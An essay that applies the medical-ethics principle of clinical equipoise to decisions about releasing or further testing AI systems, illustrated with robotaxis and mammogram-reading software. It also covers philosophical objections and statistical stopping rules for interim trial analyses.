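# Clinical equipoise as a test for when to deploy an AI system or keep testing it

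## What is clinical equipoise, and why apply it to releasing an AI system?

Clinical equipoise is a principle in medical research ethics that permits doctors to assign patients randomly to one of two treatments as long as the expert community is honestly uncertain or divided about which is better. Once the evidence settles the question, the permission ends, and patients on the worse treatment should get the better one. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman named the principle and gave it its standard form in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987). Freedman was writing about drugs and operations, but people deciding whether to release an AI system must also choose between testing further and acting on the results they already have. The system may do a job better than the humans now doing it, and it may also fail in ways that nobody has yet seen.

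In December 2025, two sides of a public argument about driverless cars drew opposite conclusions from a comparison with clinical trials. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin urged a rapid expansion of driverless cars in a New York Times essay on 2 December, noting that more than 39,000 people had died in crashes in the United States the year before. Slotkin wrote that medical researchers end a study early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. The crash record of the robotaxi company Waymo looked to Slotkin like that kind of result. A week later, *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), set the essay beside a statement by one of the two writers of *Driving Intelligence* (Bishop and Seiberth, 2026). This writer said that a drug trial that led to so many deaths would surely have been halted and investigated,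 yet manufacturers continue to test cars on public roads.

Slotkin's argument needs a fair comparison group as well as a good crash record. When researchers stop a trial for benefit, they have a control group that differs from the treated group only by chance. Nobody has such a group for robotaxis, so they are compared with human drivers who travel other roads at other speeds. For *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), Zipper interviewed researchers who doubted the comparison for that reason, wanted raw data that the company does not control, and thought the fleet had driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths. One of them, the engineer Phil Koopman, added that each software update changes the product under test, and suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after every major one. Slotkin counts updates in the cars' favour. In a 2025 radio interview,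 NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he discussed Waymos that had driven past stopped school buses, and said that a software update can quickly fix a robot's mistake, whereas impatient humans keep making theirs. Both points seem right, but drug trials offer little guidance on how to combine them, because a drug's composition doesn't change during a trial. Slotkin's essay also rests on the moral premise that a city without robotaxis is like a group of patients on placebo, with the regulator in the doctor's place.

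The opposing argument has a plainer fault. People routinely die in trials of cancer drugs, and such a trial is stopped when patients on the drug die at a higher rate than patients without it. Several readers made this point under Schneier's post. The book's co-author had anticipated it and rejected it, arguing that a drug company cannot get around the rules by pleading that people would die of cancer anyway. That is mistaken about how trials work, since a control group exists to show what would have happened anyway. The co-author did concede that drug trials and road tests are not strictly parallel, legally or functionally. The objection also leaves unanswered the narrower complaint that, in a drug trial, people other than the manufacturer examine the deaths and have a say in whether the trial continues.

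### The doctor's problem

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers divide patients by chance into groups, or arms. One arm receives the new treatment and another receives the comparator, which may be the best existing treatment or, where none exists, a placebo. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will measure, such as deaths within five years. They assign patients by chance because doctors' choices would bias the comparison. If doctors gave the new drug to their sickest patients, for example, it would look worse than it is. The usual ratio of patients between arms is one to one. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, notes that this ratio normally holds to the end, unless an interim analysis, a planned look at the data during the trial, leads the researchers to stop early or drop an arm.

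Randomised trials go back to a test of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the 1940s. According to *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?*, they have since found that many treatments clinicians strongly believed in were ineffective. This is the best reason not to let doctors skip a trial because they are confident in a treatment.

It also puts those doctors in an awkward position, because patients come for the treatment most likely to help them and the doctor assigns one at random. Patients may have reason to object. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* gives the example of a trial that compares removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour, where many women may prefer the less disfiguring operation.

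Charles Fried, a law professor at Harvard, brought the word "equipoise" into this debate in the book *Medical Experimentation* (1974). Fried held that a doctor owes the patient "unqualified fidelity", and may therefore let chance decide only when the doctor has no preference. London (2020), in *Equipoise*, reconstructs the rule as a comparison of expected value. Leave side effects out for simplicity, and suppose that treatment A has a probability p(A) of producing a benefit of size b(A), and treatment B likewise. The doctor is in equipoise when

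p(A) × b(A) = p(B) × b(B).

If two drugs each have a 75 per cent chance of helping, but one helps more when it works, the doctor must prescribe that one and cannot enrol the patient in the trial.

Fried did not think that assigning treatments by a fair lottery solved the problem. In a passage from the book's reissue, quoted in *Book review* (Dove, 2017), he argues that everyone in the trial bears the burden, including the patients who get the better treatment, because no patient's care was chosen solely for that patient's good. As Miller and Weijer (2003) read him, Fried held that equipoise never excuses a failure to obtain consent, but that consent is not enough either, because it does not replace the patient's right to a doctor's personal judgment.

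### From one doctor's doubt to a profession's

Freedman calls the state that Fried's rule demands theoretical equipoise, which is an exact balance of all the evidence for two options, hunches included. He wrote that it sits on "a knife's edge", and almost anything can upset it. People who design a trial have usually seen laboratory results or earlier patients that make the new treatment a reasonable gamble, so the balance is usually gone before the first patient enrols. If it isn't, the first results upset it. Every pair of patients in a trial contributes equally to the statistical conclusion, so a doctor who feels unable to enrol the last pair because the results already lean one way should have felt the same after the first. Even the scale of a graph can upset the balance, since two survival curves often look different well before the difference is meaningful. London adds that Fried's rule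 allows a trial of two treatments that good evidence has already shown to be equal, from which nobody would learn anything.

The difficulty was also practical. Freedman cites a trial of breast cancer surgery that foundered when doctors would not enter their patients, largely because they were not in equipoise between the operations. Some proposed remedies were drastic. The statistician Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest expected benefit to gain knowledge. The philosopher Don Marquis wondered whether anything short of an ethics of conscription could justify what researchers were doing. A milder proposal was to keep interim results from the investigators so that the results could not upset their equipoise. Freedman compared this to a doctor who avoids calling the laboratory for a patient's test results.

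Freedman's solution is to look for uncertainty in the profession as a whole rather than in the individual doctor. Clinical equipoise exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment, or soon will in the case of a new one, even if each of them has a firm opinion. London gives the clearest reason for judging uncertainty this way. Suppose half the experts are sure of A and the other half are sure of B. No individual is uncertain, so Fried's rule forbids a trial. Patients still receive A or B depending on where they live, what their insurance covers and who is on call. Banning the trial doesn't protect them from whichever treatment is worse, and it leaves the experts' disagreement unresolved.

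Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial. Clinical equipoise must exist at the start, and the design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will end it. The second condition, which gets less attention, rules out trials too small to persuade anyone. It also counts against what Freedman, following the clinical researcher Alvan Feinstein, called "fastidious" trials, which test a treatment under such tightly controlled conditions that practising doctors can learn nothing from the results.

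On Freedman's criterion, equipoise ends when the evidence for B is so strong that "no open-minded clinician informed of the results would still favor A". Until then, a trial may continue even if the results favor B, for instance because the sample is still small or side effects remain possible. Freedman considers a hard case in which an ethics committee asks the investigators whether they would want B for their own families, and they say yes. He thought the trial was still ethical, though many people would disagree. His reason was that medicine licenses doctors for knowledge that the profession has validated, not for "a superior capacity for guessing". Investigators who strongly prefer one treatment may have to tell patients so, and should add that equally competent colleagues do not share the preference.

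Freedman leaves this judgment to the people who know the interim results, either the investigators or a data monitoring committee, an independent group that follows the results while the trial runs. But Freedman does not say how they should tell an open-minded dissenter from a stubborn one, and admits that some ethical problems about when to stop will remain because human judgment is arbitrary. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* also calls clinical equipoise necessary but not sufficient to justify a trial, because a doctor must still judge whether the trial suits the particular patient.

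### Four states for an AI system

Fried and Freedman both based their rules on the duties of physicians, but an AI company is not a physician. London instead bases equipoise on the equal standing of persons. Economists and psychologists also run randomised trials that expose people to risk, and it would be strange to hold the same experiment with the same risks to a different moral standard because the person in charge had no medical degree. Under London's rule, when a study involves people whose basic interests are under threat, each of them must receive care at least as good as what a reasonable minority of the relevant experts would consider best. This rule doesn't require a drug or a doctor, but it was written for research, and whether it also fits a decision to release a product is open to dispute. The principle of equipoise is disputed too. One common criticism, listed in *Uncertainty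 and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, is that its authority weakens when people outside the expert community believe, rightly or wrongly, that the uncertainty has gone.

Carried over to AI, the principle distinguishes four states.

| State | What informed experts think | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | Nobody yet has good grounds to prefer the system to current practice | Test it without letting anyone depend on it |
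| Equipoise | Some would prefer the system, others current practice, and each side has evidence | Run a trial that can settle the disagreement |
| Equipoise disturbed in the system's favour | No open-minded expert would still choose current practice | Deploy, or give a defence for withholding |
| Equipoise disturbed against the system | No open-minded expert would choose the system | Do not deploy |

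Suppose a company has developed software to read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, for a screening service where two radiologists now read every image. The company trained the software on one hospital's archive, and it does well on other images from that archive. No radiologist would replace a colleague with it on that evidence. The company can test it on stored images from elsewhere, then run it silently in a working clinic, where it records its readings but nobody acts on them. Similarly, doctors often need uncontrolled studies to work out a drug's dose and how to give it before a proper trial can begin. Enthusiasm from outside the profession is no substitute for this work. Freedman's example is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters pressed politicians for a trial. Freedman held that such a trial would be unethical without any support among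 experts.

Suppose that, on stored images, the software finds some cancers that both radiologists missed but also flags healthy women. Some radiologists think it would save lives, while others expect needless biopsies and suspect that many of the extra cancers would never have done harm. This is equipoise, and the service may randomly assign women to either kind of reading. Freedman's second condition then determines what the trial should measure. Counting only the cancers found could not persuade the sceptics, who already accept that the software finds more, but they might be persuaded if the trial also counted cancers that a reader missed and that surfaced before the next screening. For the same reason, the trial should use ordinary clinics with their ageing machines.

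If the software does better on the endpoints that the sceptics themselves thought important, equipoise no longer exists, and a service that keeps using two radiologists owes the women it screens an explanation. Its scanners may produce images unlike any in the trial, or it may lack the money. It may also say that the trial was too short to reveal a rare and serious failure. Freedman counts unresolved side effects among the reasons equipoise can persist, so a well-founded doubt of this kind returns the software to the trial stage. But the principle is harder to apply if the feared failure is so rare that no feasible trial would show it. Freedman's second condition then fails, because experts disagree and no study can be expected to settle their disagreement.

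The trial may instead show that the software misses more cancers than the radiologists do, in which case the service should not use it. No informed expert would then prefer it to current practice, which was also true at the start, but the software now needs improvement rather than more testing. It might also fail only in women with dense breast tissue, which hides tumours on an X-ray. Freedman allowed for results that end equipoise for one definable subgroup but not for the rest.

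A judgment about equipoise therefore applies only to a particular version of a system, used on a particular population and compared with a particular alternative. The same software might be in equipoise with two experienced radiologists but plainly better than the care available in a district with no radiologist. Being this specific matters more for AI than for drugs because AI systems change version so often.

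Participants in the December 2025 dispute disagree about which of these states Waymo's cars are in. Slotkin thinks the evidence has disturbed equipoise in the cars' favour, while *Driving Intelligence*'s co-author argues as though it had gone against them. Several of the researchers Zipper interviewed think the question is still open. One of them, the engineer Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, is "quite confident" that independent researchers will eventually find driverless journeys safer, but says he lacks the information to know whether they are safer today. Freedman would have seen no contradiction in this, because an expert can expect a result, and even hope for it, while granting that the evidence so far need not convince a colleague who expects the opposite.

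## Is equipoise a sound test, and does it fit a decision to release?

Philosophers have argued over Freedman's principle for more than thirty years, mostly with drug trials in mind. Some of their objections are much weaker when applied to the decision to release a product, but the objection that treating one patient differs from setting a policy is stronger.

### One patient or everyone

The philosopher Fred Gifford has argued since the 1990s that Freedman made two changes and presented them as one. Freedman replaced a narrow scientific question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure more than a placebo in a uniform group, with the practical question of whether the drug is better overall for the patients doctors actually see. He also changed whose uncertainty counts, from the individual doctor's to the profession's. These changes are independent, since a single doctor can be unsure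 about the practical question and the profession can be unsure about the narrow one. Only the change to the profession's uncertainty lets a trial run longer, and Gifford thinks the word "clinical" made that change seem more grounded in medical practice than it was.

The move also requires a threshold for expert agreement, which Freedman never supplied. A single holdout can keep a trial going if equipoise lasts until every expert agrees, but if it ends once most agree, it will last barely longer than a typical doctor's own uncertainty. London's standard, a reasonable minority, falls somewhere in between, but London doesn't say how small the minority may be.

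Gifford's more serious complaint is that the same evidence can be good enough for treating one patient and too weak for setting a policy. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose experts see a 60 per cent chance that a new treatment, A, saves ten more lives per thousand patients than B, the one in use, and a 40 per cent chance that it saves ten fewer. A patient who needs treatment today should get A, which on average saves

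(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

more lives per thousand. A health service could adopt A for the same reason, but it would do better to find out first which treatment is superior. It would then gain ten lives per thousand if A won and lose none if B won, because it would simply keep B. Its average gain would be 0.6 × 10 = 6 per thousand. The service can learn more before it commits itself, which the patient cannot. But while it learns, an average of two more patients per thousand die on B than would have died on A, and Freedman wanted a principle under which nobody in a trial makes that kind of sacrifice.

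Gifford also imagines a profession whose members share all their background beliefs and are exactly undecided between A and B. Even slight evidence for A would lead all of them to favor it. Freedman's criterion would then require the trial to stop, although nobody would approve a drug on so little evidence. Real experts' beliefs vary more, so equipoise lasts longer, but it's odd for the length of a trial to depend on how much those beliefs vary.

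*Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, which Charles Weijer co-wrote, offers a partial answer. Early trends in a trial often disappear, so evidence that would convince a whole profession usually arrives only near the trial's planned end. The paper also treats equipoise as a standard of evidence, by which an ethics committee should ask whether experts who all knew the evidence would disagree, so that ignorance doesn't count as uncertainty. This still doesn't answer Gifford's point, because well-informed experts could agree on what to give a patient now and also agree that it is too soon to change national practice.

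For a release decision, the remedy is to ask the experts directly whether to release the system. A radiologist might let software give an extra opinion on one puzzling mammogram but refuse, on the same evidence, to let it replace the second reader in every clinic nationwide.

### Research is not therapy, and release is not research

Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, would drop the principle altogether. They think it wrongly combines the idea that a trial needs an open question worth answering with the idea that no participant may receive a treatment doctors know to be inferior. Nobody disputes the first, but they think the second doesn't follow from it. Their example is a new drug for depression that has looked promising in an early study. Researchers don't yet know whether it beats a placebo, and they have a good reason to use one. Depression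 often lifts by itself, so if the new drug merely matched an old one, perhaps neither had done anything. But equipoise forbids the placebo trial because effective antidepressants already exist.

Miller and Brody also deny that a randomised trial could ever count as ordinary good care. A doctor who picked drugs by tossing a coin, without knowing which one the patient was taking, would be "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine". Because they still accept such trials, they conclude that researchers have different duties from doctors. On their view, research should benefit future patients without exploiting present ones. To prevent exploitation, the study must have value and a sound method, the researchers must choose participants fairly and obtain their consent, an independent body must review the plan, and the risks must not be excessive, however valuable the expected knowledge.

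Weijer and Paul Miller (not Franklin Miller, Brody's co-author) defend the doctor's duty of care. They point out that the bans on murder and fraud apply across very different activities, so a difference in purpose doesn't prove a difference in duties. They argue that patients in a trial still depend on a doctor's knowledge and discretion, and that Franklin Miller and Brody's rules would require the doctor to set aside obligations those patients had every reason to rely on. They also object that "not excessive" gives an ethics committee no standard to apply. London agrees, because Franklin Miller and Brody let researchers trade participants' health for knowledge without saying how to measure the knowledge or how much health it is worth.

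London's own version does not depend on the doctor's role. It separates people's basic interests, which include the health and freedom they need to form and pursue any plan of life, from personal interests such as their time, comfort and particular projects. Researchers may ask volunteers to give up some personal interests, as long as they don't count a volunteer's basic interests for less than anyone else's. This is the basis of London's reasonable-minority rule for people who are ill. For procedures that serve only the research, London suggests a limit on risk based on what society accepts in comparable public service, such as volunteer firefighting.

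*Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) presents both sides of the debate in the BMJ. Hey, London and Weijer argued that equipoise also prevents pointless trials. They cited aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. Researchers ran 64 trials of it, although the estimate of its effect had settled after the first 12. The remaining 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care and added little knowledge. The example is weaker support for equipoise than it seems, because Miller and Brody's framework would also have stopped the later trials on the grounds that they had no question worth answering.

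Annette Rid and Franklin Miller object that defenders of equipoise are inconsistent. In a trial of stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, defenders let researchers thread a catheter towards a participant's heart purely to take measurements, because the study needs them. In a trial of a drug for angina, the chest pain that narrowed arteries cause, they forbid a placebo that the study may need just as much. Rid and Miller ask why the source of the risk should matter if its level is acceptable in both cases. They think London's version of equipoise has the same flaw. London, Weijer and Hey admitted that equipoise can be hard to assess, but replied that the rival frameworks are no clearer and demand more altruism from patients.

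Rid and Miller make the stronger case when a trial is short and the condition is mild, but their reasoning doesn't carry over well to products. They justify some harm to participants on the grounds that a study produces knowledge and that the participants agreed to help produce it. A woman whose clinic has bought mammogram software did not come to produce knowledge, and she gets the software's reading in place of a radiologist's. The rule against inferior treatment is therefore easier to justify for a released product than for a trial.

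### What people mean by the word

Defenders and critics of equipoise roughly agree on what Freedman meant, but people who invoke it in practice often use the word differently. Nix and Weijer (2021), in *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials*, collected 47 articles from the first half of 2020 about equipoise in trials of COVID-19 treatments. They counted one article twice, for a total of 48. They judged 33 uses consistent with the concept, nearly all of them in arguments for running a trial. The other 15 presented a loss of equipoise as a threat to trials. Six held that a doctor's own preference destroys equipoise, five that widespread use of a treatment does, three that patients' preferences do, and one that an expectation of benefit does. Nix and Weijer reject all of these claims, but allow an exception for the rare treatment whose effect is as dramatic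 as that of Pasteur's rabies vaccine.

The tally makes the concept look a little better than it should, because they had already excluded 21 articles that used the word ambiguously, and Weijer is one of the concept's chief defenders. But they are right that doctors' widespread prescribing of an unproven drug didn't show whether it worked. This matters for AI because a chatbot's popularity is equally poor evidence of whether it gives good medical advice.

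For *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?*, Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 clinical researchers, 15 chairs of research ethics boards and 15 philosophers and bioethicists between 2016 and 2019. The interviewees gave seven different definitions of equipoise, and two people could not define it. Fourteen defined it as Freedman did, as disagreement within the medical community, but eleven of them were philosophers, two were researchers and one was an ethics chair. Thirty-five of the 45 found the concept helpful, but nobody offered a threshold for how much disagreement it requires. When asked how they would check for equipoise, 15 people proposed reviewing the literature, while six of the ethics chairs relied on the claims of the investigator who wanted to run the trial.

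The sample was small and most of those invited did not take part, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The reliance on investigators is still worrying for release decisions, where the developer would be vouching for its own product.

Dewar and colleagues chose stroke researchers partly because their field had recently argued over a real case. Many specialists were treating strokes by removing the clot mechanically, although three sound trials had found no benefit. Some thought it unethical to enrol patients in another trial, because randomisation might deny them the procedure. Equipoise was fading if it depends on what experts believe, but not if it depends on the evidence. Later trials, with newer devices and more careful patient selection, found a large benefit, so the specialists were right about the procedure, though the evidence they had at the time could not have shown it.

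Shamy and Fedyk (2018), in *Equipoise and the Ethical Justification of RCTs*, would abandon clinical equipoise because of this confusion. They argue that a principle treats people unfairly when different committees apply it differently, and that thirty years without an agreed way to apply it suggest none is coming. This seems too quick, since courts use "reasonable doubt" without an agreed measure of it and most people would still keep that standard. But anyone who appeals to equipoise in a release decision should say beforehand whose disagreement counts and how they will look for it.

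### Who owes the duty when there is no doctor?

Medical researchers have already had to ask whether equipoise makes sense without a doctor, because cluster-randomised trials often involve nobody who is treating the participants. These trials assign whole villages, schools or clinics to one option or another. In one trial in rural Uganda, some villages received group therapy for depression and others kept only what they already had.

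*Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* puts the state in the doctor's place. People who volunteer for research serve the public and trust the state to protect them in return. The state therefore owes them competent care, and ethics committees check for equipoise on its behalf. By this standard the Ugandan trial was acceptable. The therapy had worked in richer countries, but people in the region were often reluctant to talk directly about sensitive matters, so experts would probably have disagreed about whether it would work there. The control villages also lost nothing they would otherwise have had.

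This argument assumes that participants volunteered, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who lives where a company runs robotaxis. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (MacKay, 2018) starts instead from the goods that governments owe all their residents, such as personal security, health care and education. MacKay argues that a government should provide each good through the best proven policy that respects people's rights and that it could sustain with a just share of its resources. It may authorise an experiment only if, for each arm, experts either reasonably disagree about whether it is better than that policy or know that it is. MacKay calls this requirement policy equipoise. London now also defines equipoise to cover rival policies as well as rival treatments.

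Policy equipoise changes what a system is compared with. Software that reads mammograms in a district with no radiologist may be better than nothing, but if the health service could justly afford to send a radiologist there, MacKay's rule is to compare the software with the radiologist. Otherwise a government could make almost any system look good by neglecting the people who will use it. But someone has to decide what a just budget would pay for, and MacKay admits that reasonable people disagree about this.

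MacKay's rule applies most clearly where a government runs, funds or licenses a system, and less clearly to a private developer that needs no licence. The philosopher Kukla, whose view MacKay discusses, argues that all researchers, simply as human beings, have a duty not to prevent participants from getting care they are entitled to. A developer plausibly has a similar duty, which it would breach by persuading a clinic to replace good radiologists with worse software. But MacKay doubts that ordinary people and researchers have the far more demanding duty to provide everyone with what justice entitles them to.

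If MacKay is right, equipoise can determine when a developer must not release a system, but it can't by itself oblige the developer to release one that has proved better. That obligation would fall mainly on the health service or government that owes people the benefit. A regulator that blocks a proven system may be denying people something they are entitled to. A company that withholds a life-saving system may also be acting wrongly, but that would follow from a general duty to help others, which is a different argument from Freedman's or MacKay's.

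### People who never agreed

Cluster trials also raise the question of who counts as a participant. When researchers assign doctors to a new way of working, the doctors are the subjects, but it is unclear whether their patients are too. Cyclists who share the road with robotaxis are in a similar position to those patients. They may be affected as much as the passengers, but they never agreed to take part.

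London's standard relies on consent more than it first appears to. The support of a reasonable minority of experts makes it permissible to offer someone a place in a trial, and a person who distrusts that minority can decline. Because the cyclist and other bystanders have no such choice, that level of support seems too weak a test for them. The evidence should persuade most informed experts that the system will leave bystanders no worse off. A public body that answers to bystanders should also make the decision, because they cannot each decide for themselves.

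However, cyclists' lack of consent is not enough to justify keeping robotaxis off the road. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk or exhausted drivers either, and they would still face those drivers without robotaxis. Their lack of consent does rule out exposing them to extra danger so that passengers travel more comfortably or a company learns faster. A fleet's average effect on safety is therefore not enough to justify releasing it. If a fleet reduced deaths overall but killed more cyclists, equipoise might have ended in the fleet's favour for passengers and against it for cyclists. London's test already works this way in medicine, because it depends on what experts would recommend for each individual.

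### The version that survives

The version of equipoise that best withstands these objections combines a form of MacKay's policy equipoise with London's concern for each person's basic interests. The test is whether informed experts can still reasonably disagree about releasing a particular version of a system, to particular people and on a particular scale, when the alternative is the best arrangement those people could justly have. This test doesn't depend on anyone being a doctor, and it avoids Gifford's gap because the experts judge the policy itself.

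The equipoise test requires experts to agree on what kind of evidence could change their minds. Picchio (2025), in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, defends policy equipoise but points out that Freedman could take this agreement for granted in medicine, where doctors broadly accept that good trials settle disputes. Economists don't broadly accept this. Angus Deaton, for instance, doubts that a trial in one place tells us much about another unless we also know why the policy worked. Robotaxis seem closer to economics. Slotkin and Koopman disagree about how a software update affects the value of a car's past record, so another million miles might not settle their dispute. The sceptics and the enthusiasts should therefore write down which results would change their minds before a release trial begins.

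Experts may also be in equipoise about an intervention at one scale but not at another. *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* raises the problem of an intervention that has worked in a small trial and that a government now wants to expand. Experts may have no doubts about mammogram software in the three keen hospitals that tested it, yet still disagree about how it would do in four hundred hospitals with older scanners and busier staff. Such disagreement justifies a further trial, and it also justifies releasing the software to some hospitals before others.

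But this also decides which patients benefit first. MacKay (2020) notes in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* that random assignment distributes benefits as well as producing evidence. Some researchers have tried to justify withholding a treatment from a control group by promising to provide it later. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* rejects that defence because, if withholding the treatment is wrong, it isn't clear why delaying it would be right. A health service that makes some hospitals wait for the software therefore needs a better reason than a promise to provide it later. It could point to real doubt about how the software will perform in those hospitals, or to a shortage of the people and machines needed to run it.

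## How do trials decide when to stop?

A health service that gives mammogram software to some hospitals before others will see results long before the comparison is complete, and somebody must decide whether an early lead is good enough to act on. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s. They usually use a stopping rule, a threshold set in advance at which interim results end a trial. The rule limits how often researchers announce a benefit that doesn't exist. It is more exact than Freedman's test of what an open-minded clinician would still favour, but it doesn't measure what experts believe.

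### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers measure the difference between two arms in standard errors. One standard error is roughly the difference that chance produces when the two options are equally good. By convention, a difference of 1.96 standard errors or more, in either direction, is statistically significant, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 per cent of the time. But the 5 per cent applies to a single look at the finished data. If researchers look repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, chance alone will produce one more than 5 per cent of the time.

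Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast the risk grows. With two looks the false-positive rate is 8 per cent, with five it is 14, with ten 19 and with a hundred 37. Anyone who keeps looking for ever is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually. Some accounts give 23 per cent for five looks, which comes from

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226.

That sum would be right if each look used only new patients. In a real trial, the fifth look includes everyone counted at the fourth, so the two results are closely correlated (about 0.89), and the later look adds much less than another 5 per cent to the risk.

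Many cancer trials in the early 1970s checked their results repeatedly without a rule for when to stop. Pocock surveyed 40 of them and found that 33 had analysed their results before the trial ended, typically every four to six months. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Companies face the same problem when they show two versions of a web page to different users and watch the results come in. In the simulations of *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking the results four times without correcting for the repeated checks pushed the error rate above 11 per cent.

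### Four ways to set the threshold

Pocock's method raises the threshold by the same amount at every look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. With five looks, a result must reach 2.41 standard errors each time, a significance level of 0.0158 instead of 0.05.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping threshold that starts high and falls with each look at the data. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the threshold at look j of K as c√(K/j). For five looks, c is about 2.04, and the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Only an extreme result would stop the trial at the first look, but the threshold at the last look is only slightly above the ordinary 1.96.

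The Haybittle-Peto rule, which is simpler still, requires a difference of three standard errors to stop at any interim look and uses something close to the usual threshold at the end. *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables* (2017) notes that early stopping is then unlikely, which suits researchers who want to keep collecting data unless the difference is extreme. Many trials use an even stricter interim significance level of 0.001 and leave the final level at exactly 0.05, which raises the error rate slightly above the intended one. For a version with four looks and a one-sided target of 2.5 per cent, *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) puts the true rate at 2.54 per cent.

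Pocock's rule and O'Brien and Fleming's both assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks at the data, which committees can seldom schedule. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983. Under their method, researchers choose a function before the trial that sets how much of the 5 per cent false-positive risk they may have used by the time a given fraction of the data is in. One family of functions uses 5 × t^ρ percentage points by fraction t. With ρ = 1, they have used 2.5 points by the halfway mark, and the thresholds are close to Pocock's. With ρ = 3, they have used only about 0.6, and the thresholds resemble O'Brien and Fleming's. If the committee meets at 53 per cent of the data instead of 50, the statistician recalculates the threshold, which is valid as long as nobody chose the date because the results looked good.

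Results from software arrive daily, and a newer group of methods lets people check them whenever they like. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares these "anytime-valid" methods with older ones. The newer methods control the error rate however often anyone checks, but usually need more data to reach the same conclusion.

### One trial under two rules

Suppose a screening service randomly assigns women either to two radiologists or to one radiologist and the software. It counts the missed cancers in each arm that surface before the next screening. Between looks at the data, 20,000 women join each arm. The software's lead is the number of cancers missed in the two-radiologist arm minus the number missed in the software arm. If the two kinds of reading are equally good, each missed cancer is equally likely to be in either arm, and the standard error of the lead is about the square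 root of the total number missed. At the second look, for example, the two-radiologist arm has missed 82 cancers and the software arm 50, so the lead is (82 − 50)/√132 = 2.79 standard errors.

| Look | Missed by two radiologists | Missed with software | Lead in standard errors | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 29 | 1.32 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 82 | 50 | 2.79 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
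| 3 | 121 | 85 | 2.51 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 161 | 125 | 2.13 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 202 | 160 | 2.21 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Under Pocock's rule, the service stops the trial at the second look and reports that the software prevents 39 per cent of missed cancers. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, it continues to the end and reports 21 per cent. The software does better in both trials, but a service that had to weigh those cancers against needless biopsies might adopt it at 39 per cent and not at 21.

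*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes O'Brien and Fleming's rule as, in effect, requiring the same absolute lead at every look, which helps explain the disagreement. Here that lead is about 39 cancers, which the software reaches only at the end. Pocock's rule requires a lead of about 20 at the first look and 46 at the last, so it is easier to meet early and harder to meet late.

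After the second look, the radiologists' arm missed another 120 cancers and the software arm another 110, so continuing the trial led to ten extra missed cancers among women in the radiologists' arm. Nobody could have known at the time that the number would be so small. Based on the trend up to the second look, a committee would have expected 48 extra missed cancers.

The rules can also disagree in the other direction. Pocock describes a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, a difference of 2.06 standard errors. By Pocock's rule this was "interesting but inconclusive". The same result would have been just significant under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, published a year later. Researchers who chose a rule after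 seeing the data could therefore choose whether to call the difference significant.

Statisticians disagree about which rule is best, partly because they have different goals. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* recommends Pocock's rule for animal experiments, where using fewer animals is a goal in itself. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, find O'Brien and Fleming's rule the most intuitive because it is strictest early on, when the results are least stable. For a screening service, the choice might depend on how easily it could reverse its decision. If the radiologists would have left for other jobs by the time a mistake came to light, the service has good reason to be strict early on.

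### Harm and futility

Trials also stop because the new treatment seems harmful, and researchers usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The US drug regulator, the FDA, advises that this is usually appropriate in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Less evidence can be enough because participants can return to the standard treatment, which they would have received anyway, and people can decide against a drug without knowing exactly how harmful it is.

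This means that a trial can stop for harm while some open-minded experts still favour the new treatment, which is earlier than Freedman's criterion strictly requires. Stopping more readily for harm than for benefit is reasonable as long as the standard treatment is tolerable. But if many people are dying on the standard treatment, abandoning a better one because of a false alarm also leads to deaths, and checking the data repeatedly produces false alarms about harm as well as benefit. The FDA allows for this by recognising that when the main results are starting to show a benefit, it may be worth measuring a suspected harm more precisely before giving up on the treatment.

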